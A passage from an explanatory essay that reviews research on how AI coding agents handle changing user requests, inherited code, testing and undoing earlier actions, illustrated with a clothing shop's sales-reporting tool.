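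Agents were much better at adding something new. When a request depended on information they couldn't have had earlier, they implemented it on the first try in 77.3% of cases. However, about a tenth of those successes left some other requirement unmet, and 11.4% of requirements that had once worked failed at a later check. Models varied a lot in how well they kept earlier work intact. Grok 4.6 preserved 72% of its working requirements, and GPT-6 Astra preserved all 57 that the researchers could follow.

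The researchers also examined all 263 attempts that still failed after corrections. In three quarters of them, the agent had not tested the feature the way a user would reach it, or had tested a substitute. On the nine tasks that no model completed, about a third of the failures came from parts of the program that handled the same information inconsistently. On tasks that some models completed, this caused under 3% of failures. The shop's second currency could easily lead to this kind of failure if the agent added a currency to the stored sales but the charts still treated every amount as pounds. An estimate of rework should therefore include time for finding what the change broke.

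### How many requests an agent could have foreseen

The 61 tasks contain 147 later requirements, some of them small groups of related features. For each one, a coding agent read the conversation up to that point and wrote down up to three likely follow-ups. It then looked at the real request and judged how foreseeable it had been. One of the researchers reviewed every judgement. The results were:

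- 42 followed a direction that earlier requests supported. For 16 of these, the earlier requests also largely settled the exact behaviour, and building it early carried little risk.
- 85 took a new direction or needed information that the user hadn't yet given.
- 20 had only weak support in earlier requests.

Some later requests in the Excalidraw task were easier to foresee than others. Once the user had asked for a menu for creating and converting shapes, it was clear that choosing an option should create or convert one. There was only a weak hint that the user would want arrows that find a new route, and no hint of blur effects.

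The menu example also shows that a foreseeable request may not be a change of goal. Feng and colleagues judged that more than half of the 16 completed something the user had already asked for. An agent that read the first request carefully would build these things even if it gave no thought to flexibility. But requirements from this group of 16 already worked before the user asked for them in only 44 of 179 checks, or about 25%. For requirements that needed new information, the figure was 1 in 956.

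These counts give a rough value for q, the chance that a change is one the agent prepared for. If an agent prepares for every direction that earlier requests support, q is 42/147, or about 0.29. Take the earlier example, where the flexible build takes 3 extra hours, a foreseen change saves 8 hours of rework, and an unforeseen one wastes 1 hour. The average saving per change is then

0.29 × 8 − 0.71 × 1 ≈ 1.6 hours

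The structure takes 3 hours to build, so it wouldn't be worth building even if one change were certain. The answer depends on what counts as foreseen:

| Requests counted as foreseen | q | Average saving per change | Changes needed to repay 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction supported (42 of 147) | 0.29 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 |
| The same, without unrelated requests (42 of 115) | 0.37 | 2.3 hours | 1.3 |
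| Exact behaviour also clear, at little risk (16 of 147) | 0.11 | about 0 | never |

The top row is the better guide for an agent that only leaves room for a feature, because such an agent needs to know the direction but not the details. The bottom row is closer to the case of an agent that builds the feature before anyone asks for it, which violates YAGNI.

The middle row leaves out 32 of the 147 later requirements because they have nothing in common with the preceding work except the program they belong to. The researchers started from real requests but decided what came next, and a real owner's next request would probably be more closely related to the last one. Leaving those 32 out raises q to at most 0.37, which still isn't enough for a single change.

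The calculation is only an illustration for two other reasons. First, FeatureLoop's users only add requirements and never replace or cancel one, so the test has nothing like the shop owner's switch from CSV files to a live database. Cancellations would make preparation look worse, since structure built for a feature is wasted if the user then drops that feature. Second, the hours in the rule are invented, because the researchers didn't measure how much time preparation would have saved.

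One structure can also serve several changes. FeatureLoop's tasks have 2.4 later requirements on average. If the same structure served all of them, it would save about 3.8 hours, and the flexible build would be slightly better after all. But the researchers chose how many requirements to include, and real users might add more or fewer.

The value of q also varies widely between decisions, so a low average is a good reason not to build a general-purpose sales reader, but it isn't a reason to leave out a small addition such as the currency field. The 0.29 also doesn't apply directly to Parnas's way of dividing a program, which needs a less exact guess. To find the right figure, someone would have to check how many of the 85 unpredictable requests would have fallen inside a single well-chosen module.

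The 85 are also relevant to asking questions. Many users won't know what they want here until they have tried a first version, so a quick draft is probably more useful than a long interview or a general design.

### Whether agents follow a change

Preparation is wasted if the agent doesn't notice that the goal has changed, or notices but keeps pursuing the old one. Even when users state that their goals have changed, agents lose track of some of the changes.

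In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) took problems with known answers and worked backwards from each to write a conversation whose last message completes the original problem. Earlier messages leave out details, give values that the user later corrects, or ask for a related task first. For example, a user looks for a restaurant in New York, changes the location to Brooklyn, and then asks to book a table. They could then test nine models on conversations with six changes and mark the final answers automatically.

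GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of school mathematics problems when it saw each one whole and 80.5% when the problem emerged through six changes. The problems are easy for it, so nearly all of the loss must come from difficulty keeping track of the user's changes. On repairs to real software, its score fell only from 86% to 80%, or three tasks out of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one fewer task.

Three other models, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, fell to zero on the software repairs. That probably reflects the test's limits more than an inability to follow the user. GPT 5.1 often used all 100 actions allowed per message, nearly all of them to search through files. When Tack and colleagues doubled the limit for two models that tended to reach it, one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 76% with or without the goal changes.

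InterruptBench, a test by Zou and colleagues, interrupts six models during 165 web tasks, normally 60% of the way through. When the user added to the request, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks, and the weakest about 23%. Success rates levelled off after about ten further actions, so agents tended to adapt quickly or not at all. When the user corrected a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed just over half of the tasks, while most models completed almost none if they never received the correction. These results aren't compared with agents that had the full request from the start, so the remaining failures could come from the interruption or from the difficulty of the tasks.

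Acknowledging a change is easier than acting on it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that are now old on 315 customer-service tasks for a bank, an airline and a shop. A simulated customer moves through a list of goals, for example from proving their identity to reviewing payments and then disputing one. The researchers counted a model as having recovered from a change if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't hand the customer over to a person. On a set of new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. But on the tasks themselves, Claude scored 70% and GPT-4o 60%. An agent may acknowledge that a report now covers three shops and two currencies, and still leave half of it in pounds.

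The customers in that test also move from one task to the next. They don't usually ask the agent to rebuild something it has already made, which is the harder part of the shop owner's request.

Changes that the user never states are harder still. HorizonBench gives a model six months of conversation with a simulated user. At some point the user mentions a life event that has changed a preference, but doesn't state the new preference. For example, a user who enjoyed long philosophical discussions becomes a chief executive and now wants direct answers. The model must then choose among five replies, one of which fits the old preference.

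Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Scores were low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. All 25 models slightly favoured the outdated reply, which made up 29% of their wrong answers, compared with 25% if those answers had been spread evenly.

A follow-up on 200 questions is more useful for designing agents. Two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, did no better when given only the relevant conversations, so the length of the history wasn't the problem. But adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 percentage points and Gemini's by 11.

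Suppose the shop owner writes on Tuesday, "Sorry for the slow reply, I was signing the lease on the new place in Calais." These results suggest that on Wednesday an agent could easily build a report for one shop and one currency, even if it remembers the lease. It should ask at once whether the report needs to cover Calais. The owner can answer in a few seconds, and the answer gives the agent the kind of explicit statement that helped the models in the follow-up.

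### What to measure in real projects

Researchers could measure q directly. Before work starts, the agent would list the changes it thinks most likely, and the user would not see the list. Afterwards, an independent reviewer would count how many of the actual changes were on it. FeatureLoop's labellers did something similar, but for requests that researchers had put in order. The labellers also made their final judgements after seeing what came next, which tends to make events look more predictable than they were.

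A little over 300 goal changes would be enough to measure a q of about 0.3 to within five percentage points. If the 6.6% rate is roughly right, SWE-chat alone contains more than a thousand sessions in which the user redirected the goal. Researchers could show an agent the start of each session, have it predict what the user will ask for next, and compare the prediction with what the user actually asked for.

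It is harder, though possible, to work out from existing records how often goals change over several days. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) brings together 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, including SWE-chat's first release. A researcher could group the sessions that belong to the same piece of work and count how often its goal changed between the first day and the last. They would need to note whether each change was a reaction to a draft or to something outside the project, because faster agents would make only the reactions to drafts happen sooner. They would also need data on the jobs that users gave up on, which public records mostly leave out but a company that runs agents for its own staff would have.

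## Whether an agent's early choices make later changes harder

Even for an agent that foresees every request, a flexible build helps only if a narrow one would take longer to change. In the build rule, this extra time is Rn − Rf, the rework on a narrow build minus the rework on a flexible one, and the worked examples assumed it was 8 hours. Researchers have begun to test whether an agent's first version of a program makes its later work harder, and their results seem to conflict. In some tests, the agents' code gets steadily messier and few programs still work by the end. In the most careful comparison, agents did about as well on their own code as on the original developers' code, provided that their own code worked.

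### Programs that get messier as they grow

Orlanski and colleagues designed SlopCodeBench to make agents build on their own earlier design choices. Each of its 36 problems is divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent starts with an empty folder and a description of what the program must do, with no advice on how to structure the code. At each later checkpoint, a fresh session of the same agent gets the existing files and one new description. The agent never sees the requirements for future checkpoints or the tests used to grade its work.

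In one problem, the agent builds a code-search program that at first supports only Python. Later checkpoints add five more languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. In one run, the agent kept adding cases to a single function, which reached 117 lines and contained most of the program's decisions.

Orlanski and colleagues call this kind of decline erosion. They measure it with cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate routes through a function and rises with every "if" and every loop:

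weight of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = weight of the functions with complexity above 10 ÷ weight of all functions

Suppose a program has nine small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines. A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its line count, so each weighs 4 × 4 = 16 and together they weigh 144. If the agent puts every new feature into a tenth function until it has a complexity of 16 and 81 lines, that function weighs 16 × 9 = 144. Erosion is then 0.5, because the tenth function has half the total weight. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

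Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 human-written Python projects. The human projects also eroded over time, but less often and more slowly. This comparison of change over time is loose, because a checkpoint can involve a very different amount of work from the gap between two sampled versions of a human project.

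The best model, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints, and no agent completed a whole problem. A checkpoint counts as passed only if the program passes every test for it and for all earlier checkpoints. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% if the earlier tests are ignored, and 66.8% if only the main features count. The average cost of a checkpoint grew by a factor of 2.2 from the start of a problem to its end.

An appendix to the same study suggests that the mess did not cause the failures and the extra cost. The correlation between a program's erosion and its success at the next checkpoint was close to zero (−0.018). Erosion correlated weakly with the next checkpoint's cost (0.17), while program length correlated much more strongly (0.50). An agent has to read more of a longer program, however well designed it is. Later checkpoints may also be harder in themselves, and nobody ran them from a different starting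 program to find out.

Orlanski and colleagues also asked three GPT models for better code, using two different prompts. The first listed habits to avoid, such as deep nesting, needless checks and long if-else chains. The second told the agent to plan first, write the simple solution and tidy it afterwards. With both prompts the code started out cleaner, but in most cases it then got worse about as fast as it did without them. The prompts raised the cost of a checkpoint by about 12%, and the share of checkpoints that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the first prompt and 3.6 with the second.

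GPT 5.5's results don't fit the expectation that tidy code makes later changes go better. The first prompt cut its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The difference is only 11 checkpoints, so part of it may be chance. Code can also be tidy without being flexible, and neither prompt told the agent to prepare for changes.

### Mistakes that the next step inherits

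*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 features that developers had built in stages in real projects. For one feature, the agent first adds a command that starts a run, then one that also waits for the run to finish, and then the ability to pass files to the run. Each feature has two to ten stages, and the developers' own version of a typical stage changed 426 lines of source code. The agent works in one continuous session and gets a precise description of each stage, but no feedback on whether the previous stage worked.

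Across ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of features worked as a whole at the end. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages and completing 49.3% of features. Some drop is inevitable when several stages must all succeed. An agent with a 70% chance of passing each stage would complete a three-stage feature only 34% of the time, even if its early choices never made later stages harder.

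The new behaviour worked 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed and 22.6% of the time when it had failed. The gap appeared for every agent, and also when Wang, Wu and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature (72.6% against 29.0%). Neither comparison is perfect, because some features are hard at every stage and some agents are better at every stage. But language models that examined the failed later stages traced 72.9% of them at least partly to a defect from an earlier stage, and a human reviewer agreed in all 90 cases checked.

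Working code showed little sign of becoming harder to extend. Agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one between 67% and 78% of the time, with no downward trend as the feature grew. The runs that got that far probably had easier features and better agents, which could hide a modest decline. Among runs where the new feature worked at the end, only 3.3% had broken the program's older functions. Long sessions weren't the main problem. Pass rates were about 5 or 6 points lower in stages where the agent had to condense its record of the conversation than in comparable stages. The gap between stages that followed a success and stages that followed a failure was 48 points.

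In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, agents never realised that anything was wrong. They noticed a problem in 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of those.

Suppose Monday's program for the clothing shop counts refunds as sales. On Wednesday the agent uses the same totals to compare shops, so every figure in the comparison is too high. A flexible design would not help, because the agent would still be converting the wrong totals into two currencies. Telling the agent about the error would help, as the rounds of correction in FeatureLoop suggest.

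### Old code as a pattern for new code

An early choice can also last because agents copy it. In *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four agents had to add a function to a small web program. Each function could be written in two equally correct ways, such as returning a task's identifier as a number or as text. When the program had no similar functions to copy, all four agents preferred the same option in nearly every run. When the existing functions all used the other option, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 runs.

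The agents mostly copied code close to what they were working on. When three files about the same subject used the less usual option, 96% of the new functions did too, compared with 4% when the three files dealt with a neighbouring subject. Where an example appeared could matter more than how many examples there were. In one setting, the agent used the less usual option in 11 of 15 runs after a single example in the file that listed tasks, but never after two examples in other files.

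Monday's choices in the shop would probably spread in the same way. If the first functions that handle sales treat each amount as a bare number, the agent is likely to write later ones like that too unless somebody intervenes, which is easy to do. Zhu and colleagues made every existing function conflict with the option they wanted, then added a written rule that named the option and gave it priority over existing code. Agents chose that option in 59 of 60 runs with the rule, 38 with an example but no rule, and none without guidance. In four real open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file that agents read when they start raised success from 0 to 117 of 120 runs.

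So one sentence can stop an old habit from spreading, but it doesn't convert existing code. If the owner writes "store every amount with its currency from now on", the agent will probably do so in new functions, but Monday's sales will still have no currency, and the older functions will still only handle amounts without one. The choices in these experiments were also small, and the program worked whichever one the agent made. A poor overall design is probably much harder to change than a habit.

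### Agent code and human code as starting points

Giving an agent the same later task twice, starting from a different program each time, isolates the effect of inherited code. Two groups have done this, using human-written code for comparison.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) began with 1,377 tasks from existing coding-agent benchmarks. For each task, they deleted the code inside the functions it involved and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the rewritten code only if it passed the project's existing tests and didn't already solve the task by accident. An agent then attempted the task on both the human version and the rewritten one.

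Patel and colleagues did this with four models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) on four sets of tasks, for 16 comparisons. Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of them, better in three and equally well in one. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, 13.1 percentage points, from solving about 45% of tasks to 32%. The largest gain was 6.2 points, but it came from only 16 tasks. They ran each case once, so chance accounts for some of the variation.

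In 405 cases with full data, only one of the two versions, the human's code or the agent's rewrite, led to success. The length and complexity of the rewritten code were about the same whichever version succeeded. Changes to input checks and error handling mattered more. When the agent's rewrite had altered these, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times higher. For example, the human code might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with a blank and gives no warning. Both would pass the existing tests because none covers a missing value.

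A sales tool could easily have this fault. If its file reader silently skips any line it can't understand, the tool passes every test on Monday, when there is one till. On Wednesday the agent adds a second shop whose till writes dates differently, and the report leaves out all of that shop's sales. This is a fault in what the program does, even though the code is well organised. Such faults are only part of the explanation, since all the factors that Patel and colleagues measured together accounted for only a small part of the outcomes.

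Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 real Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. The study used five coding systems and two models, and produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

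Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code, and it was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. The gap was 14.0 points when features from earlier changes also had to keep working. On the first change of each sequence, where both runs started from identical code, the own-code runs did only 1.8 points better, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

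Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's earlier code worked. In 68% of pairs, that code already failed tests from an earlier change, and agents solved 7.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks on it than on the developers' code. The disadvantage disappeared in the other pairs. Excluding tasks that the earlier code had already solved left 619 of these pairs, in which agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95% interval from −0.5 to +6.1).

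That figure counts a success only if the earlier features also still work. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. The data are therefore consistent with no drop, but also with a drop of a few points. The 619 pairs are also easier than average, because they include only cases where the agent got all the earlier work right. A poor design might do most of its damage on hard tasks, so this comparison may understate the harm.

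When agents succeeded from both starting points, they used about 3% more tokens building on their own code, with an interval from roughly 3% fewer to 8% more. If two reasonable designs differ by about that much, a change that takes four hours on the better design takes about seven minutes longer on the other. An agent shouldn't spend three hours earlier in the project to save those seven minutes.

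Code that works at first can still cause failures later, as one reported case shows. An agent had to make a scheduling library run on a newer version of Python, which had removed some names the library relied on. The library's developer had solved this by defining replacements once for the whole file, whereas the agent corrected only the lines its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Then the project gained new code that used the same names elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version during an unrelated task.

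The agent had built narrowly, and the broader fix would have taken only a few lines.

Pan and colleagues also looked for features of an earlier change that helped the next one. The clearest was whether it had touched the functions that the next task would need. A typical increase in this overlap was associated with 14% fewer tokens and about twice the odds of success on tasks that the agent had failed when it started from the developers' code. Early work on the right functions seems to help, but the researchers could identify those functions only because they had the developers' later changes.

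### Designing for change from the start

Neither comparison directly tests a flexible build, because human code isn't necessarily flexible. *MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) came closer by having the same model write programs with and without preparation for change. In its system, a series of agents analyses the request, chooses design patterns (standard ways of dividing a program into parts), draws up a structure, reviews it, and then writes and debugs the code. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then has to change the program. It might extend what the program does, alter its inputs or outputs, change how it stores data or make it handle more errors.

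The prepared programs did better in all six comparisons on the harder problems, by 3 to 15 percentage points. In one, the chance of getting the change right within five attempts rose from 21.9% to 36.7%. Better structure may not be the main reason for these large gains.

The prepared programs were initially correct more often than the ordinary ones. For one model on one set of problems, the rates were 57% and 46%. On another set, success fell from 50.5% to 49.0% when Wang, Ling and colleagues removed the design review, and to 40.0% when they removed the debugging step instead. The prepared programs didn't need smaller changes later. On that set, GPT-4o-mini altered about 19 lines of a prepared program and 17 lines of an ordinary one. The 19 lines were a much smaller share of the program, mostly because the prepared programs were longer.

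The problems were also short programming exercises, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers didn't compare the extra work of designing with the work it saved later. Their results support careful work at the start, but they can't show whether three hours on structure would have been better than three hours on debugging.

### Why the results disagree

The five studies differ in how large the later changes are, how many there are and what the researchers compared.

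| Study | Steps | Typical later step | What the study compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlanski and colleagues | 3 to 8 | A new feature | Nothing, since agents only extend their own code | Best model passed 14.8% of checkpoints |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | 2 to 10 | 426 lines | Stages after a success and after a failure | 70.2% against 22.6% |
| Patel and colleagues | 2 | 3 files, 6 functions | Agent code and human code that pass the same tests | From 13.1 points worse to 6.2 better on agent code |
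| Pan and colleagues | 3 | 17 lines | The agent's and the developers' earlier changes | 5.6 points worse, or 1.1 worse if the earlier code works |
| Wang, Ling and colleagues | 2 | About 20 lines | Programs with and without prepared designs | 3 to 15 points better with preparation |

A later change can fail because the earlier code is wrong or because it works but is hard to extend, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two. SlopCodeBench and FeatureArc count both kinds of failure, and FeatureArc's analysis attributes most of the failure to earlier errors. When researchers start only from working code, the remaining effect is somewhere between nothing and a moderate loss.

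The size of the changes may partly explain why Patel and colleagues found a loss on code that passed its tests when Pan and colleagues found almost none. Patel and colleagues' four models lost an average of 6.7 points on tasks that each touched about five files and eleven functions, and 3.8 points on tasks that touched about one file and two functions. But one of the four, GPT-5, did slightly better on agent code in the larger tasks, so size can't explain everything. A 17-line change rarely affects a whole program, so Pan and colleagues' results apply better to an owner who wants a different date format than to one who wants a second currency.

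The number of changes could also matter. In Pan and colleagues' sequences, the gap in solving new tasks grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. But the agents' unrepaired errors also accumulate, which may explain some of that growth, and in FeatureArc the runs with no errors showed no decline. A few changes may be too few to reveal a problem, since a design can survive three changes and fail at the tenth, though a four-day job probably won't involve that many.

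Human code also has advantages unrelated to good design. Developers wrote many of the tests for the later tasks with their own code in mind, and the models may have seen that code in training. Both would make agent code look worse as a starting point than it is.

None of the five studies compares the later work required when one strong agent builds the same thing narrowly and flexibly. For small changes to working code, the evidence suggests that Rn − Rf is close to zero, so an agent has little reason to prepare for them. For changes that run through a whole program, Rn − Rf is unknown. The theory of modularity predicts that it is larger for these changes, but only if the agent has put the module boundaries in the right places.

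### What tests can protect

If errors do more damage than poor structure, an agent with spare time may do better to check its work than to generalise it. FeatureArc's figures give a rough idea of the benefit. If the first stage is right 63% of the time, and the next stage works 70% of the time after a success and 23% after a failure, the next stage works about 53% of the time overall. If better checks raised the 63% to 80%, the next stage would work about 61% of the time. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because some of the gap between 70% and 23% comes from hard features and weak agents, which checking would not change.

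Agents' own tests are a poor guide to whether new behaviour works. In FeatureArc, agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but the new behaviour worked in only 52.7% of those stages, compared with 45.2% of stages that ended with their tests failing. After a failed stage, the new behaviour worked only 24.5% of the time when the agent's tests passed.

An agent that has misunderstood a request tends to write the same misunderstanding into its tests. Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the program was wrong even though the agent had tested every requirement and its tests had passed. In 34 of them, the agent had received a description that explicitly stated the correct result.

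A useful test therefore needs an expected answer from somewhere other than the agent's reading of the request. On Monday the shop's agent could ask the owner for a past week whose takings they have already added up by hand. If the program's total differs because of refunds, the agent finds out before it builds anything else on that total. The check takes the owner a few minutes and doesn't require the agent to guess what they will want next.

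Agents also need to take their failing tests more seriously. In 367 stages of FeatureArc, the agent finished with one of its own tests failing. It attributed the failure to something unrelated or older in 321 of them, but it had run the same test on the code as it was before its changes in only 23. That check usually takes little time and would have shown whether the explanation was right.

Tests of what the owner can see make a program easier to change than tests of its internals, because they need rewriting less often. A test that checks whether the tool stores each sale as a bare number will fail on Wednesday, when the agent adds currencies, and somebody will have to rewrite the test along with the program. A test that checks last week's takings for the first shop should give the same answer however the tool stores them, so the agent can reorganise the internals without rewriting the test.

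A correct test can become wrong when the goal changes. If the owner cancels the charts, a test that checks for charts will lead the agent to preserve work that nobody wants. Pan and colleagues ran into this problem in a few of their sequences, and had to retire tests for earlier behaviour that the developers had deliberately changed. An agent should therefore record which request each test comes from, so that it can remove the test when the owner withdraws the request.

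Tests also miss problems nobody thought to check for, such as the skipped lines in the sales files or the missing names in the scheduling library. To find these, the agent could try a few unusual inputs that are likely to come up in later requests, such as a file from a different brand of till. It can do this in a few minutes without building support for any of them.

### When people inherit the code

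Agents did the later work in all of these experiments. The shop owner might instead give the files to a human programmer, who can't read thousands of lines in a minute.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files that agents created with 508 that people created in the same 100 projects, following each file for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many edits as the human files, and the edits were smaller. From the fourth month, the number of edits was similar. People made 83% of the edits to the agents' files. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of edits to the agents' files and 16.8% of edits to the human files, while new features made up 21.8% and 15.1%, respectively.

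This might mean the agents' files needed less repair. But as Sawada and colleagues point out, programmers may also have avoided files they found hard to understand, and some files may not have been in active use. Teams may also give agents different kinds of work than they do themselves. The study counts edits, not the hours spent on them, so it can't show how much time rework took.

The missing figure matters because a tangled program that gives an agent 3% more to read could delay a person by an afternoon. If a person is likely to take over the work, the agent has more reason to keep it simple and well organised, but not necessarily to make it more general, because that person would also have to read the extra structure.

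### An experiment that could settle it

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a much larger study, in which agents will redo fixes that developers once made to established open-source projects. The study will draw on a collection of more than 628,000 reported issues and compare the quality of the agents' and developers' code over successive releases. But it will measure quality by properties such as complexity and duplication, and Patel and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both found that measures like these are poor predictors of whether the next change will succeed. The study could therefore show that agents leave messier code without showing how much harder that code is to change.

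A direct test would give one strong agent a set of realistic requests and have it build three versions for each. It would build the first as simply as possible. For the second, it would have a fixed amount of extra time to prepare for changes, and would list beforehand the changes it expected. For the third, it would spend the same extra time on tests and checking. The researchers would then have the agent repair all three until they passed the same hidden tests, and count the repair work in each version's total effort. Without the repairs, they again could not tell a bad design from a wrong answer.

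People who hadn't seen any of the programs would write the later requests. They should include substitutions and cancellations as well as additions, and some should affect the whole program. A reviewer would mark which requests were on the agent's list. Fresh copies of the agent would then carry out each request several times on all three versions, while human programmers did the same for a smaller sample. The hours spent would give k, Rn, Rf and u directly, with separate figures for agents and people.

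The experiment would need about 450 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in success. This assumes that the two versions of a program would have different outcomes in about 14% of pairs, as the two starting points did among Pan and colleagues' 619 pairs. In SlopCodeBench, GPT 5.5 cost $1.51 per checkpoint, so 900 later changes of that size, two per pair, would cost about $1,400. Paying the human programmers would cost far more.

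## Which steps can be undone, and what undoing costs

All these experiments measure later changes to code, which an agent can rewrite repeatedly. But during a job lasting days, an agent also sends messages, deletes files and publishes things for other people to use, and faster coding doesn't help it undo those actions. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent can adapt to a changed goal only as far as its earlier actions allow.

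### What the agent believes and what it has done

Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's beliefs from the changes it has made in the world. Its beliefs are the conversation so far, its plan and everything it has read. In their account, beliefs are always easy to take back, because the software that runs the agent can cut the record off at an earlier point and let the agent continue from there. They sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world. Actions with no effect, such as reading a file, need no undoing. Creating a file is reversible, and sending an email is compensable because a correction can make it good. An action is irreversible if nothing can make up for it, like deleting the only copy of some data, or if making up for it would take far too many resources.

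An agent's beliefs are harder to undo on a long job than this suggests. If the shop's agent returns to Monday's record, it also loses what it learned on Tuesday about how the till marks refunds. Agents that work for days also save notes for later sessions. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on such agents and found that rollback was the rarest capability. They warn that the content of a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. For example, a summary that still mentions one shop could mislead the agent after the owner has asked for three.

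### Going back to the first conflict

When a change arrives, Zhai and colleagues measure what it costs to absorb as

adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of abandoned work

To limit the work of undoing, the agent goes through its past actions in order and finds the first compensable or irreversible one that conflicts with the new request. It returns to the point just before that action, reverses or compensates for everything it did after that point, and makes a new plan.

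Suppose the shop's agent spent five hours on the import program, published the weekly total, spent six hours on charts and then emailed the staff. Leaving the deleted files aside, the published total is the first step that conflicts with Wednesday's message, because it makes no sense for several shops. Compensating for the total and the emails takes about two hours, mostly the accountant's. Going back to just before publication also discards the charts, so it loses 2 + 6 = 8 hours. Starting again loses 2 + 11 = 13 hours, because it also discards the import program.

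Zhai and colleagues prove that this rule gives the lowest cost. An agent that goes back less far leaves the conflicting action in place, and one that goes back further abandons and compensates for more than it needs to.

The proof assumes that going further back never makes compensation cheaper. That is usually true, but a supplier might charge a fee for returning part of an order and none for returning all of it. For software, a more serious assumption is that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the new request. The shop's data format is reversible, so the agent wouldn't check it, even though the missing currency field could take longer to fix than anything else. The formula also leaves out the new work that a change requires.

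The proof only compares different points at which to cut off the history. In the shop, the agent could instead withdraw the total, correct the emails and adapt the charts. Under the rule, it would throw away six hours of charts only because it made them after publishing the total.

### Testing the rule

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of three simulated office jobs: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Each job takes 12 to 15 steps. The agent spends the first eight steps reading and drafting. The ninth step, such as sending a proposal, is normally the first it can't exactly undo. The user then changes the request in a way that contradicts that step.

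They made 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024. The main results were:

| Agent's response to the change | Quality (1 to 5) | Wasted steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Started again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Went back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Carried on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |

Going back to the first action that conflicted with the user's change produced work about as good as starting again and wasted far fewer steps. The waste was low mostly because the test always sends the change straight after the action it contradicts, so the agent has only one step to throw away. A real user may send the change two days later, when there may be more to undo. Going back also used 17% more tokens than starting again.

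The evidence that going back is better than carrying on is weaker than the overall scores suggest. When half of the available tools were compensable or irreversible, carrying on scored slightly higher (2.96 against 2.84), and when three quarters were, the two scores were equal. These are the jobs where undoing conflicts should matter most. The breakdown also fits poorly with the table above, because the overall score for carrying on (2.78) equals the lowest of its four averages.

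Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 2.07 when it went back, 2.08 when it ignored the change, and 2.48 when it started again. Zhai and colleagues think that going back helps only if an agent can make a coherent new plan afterwards, which is plausible. With DeepSeek-V3, the benefit of going back also depended on the kind of change. It was largest for restrictions (2.72 against 1.92 for carrying on) and absent for additions, which often leave earlier work valid.

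The tools were simulated, and a second copy of DeepSeek judged the results. A simulation like this can't show what a real person does after receiving a proposal and before receiving the correction.

Zhai and colleagues also rate jobs by the share of available tools that are reversible or have no effect on the world. If the share is 0.75, they expect at least 25 of every 100 actions to be hard to undo. That follows only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. The risk depends on which tools the agent uses and what it uses them on. An agent with four tools, one of which sends email, might read files 98 times and send two emails. Another agent might have a hundred tools, only one of which deletes storage, and still destroy a company's records in one step.

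### What each safeguard leaves behind

An agent cannot recall a delivered email, however well it plans, so Zhai and colleagues recommend making the actions of its tools easier to undo. Engineers already have several ways to do this.

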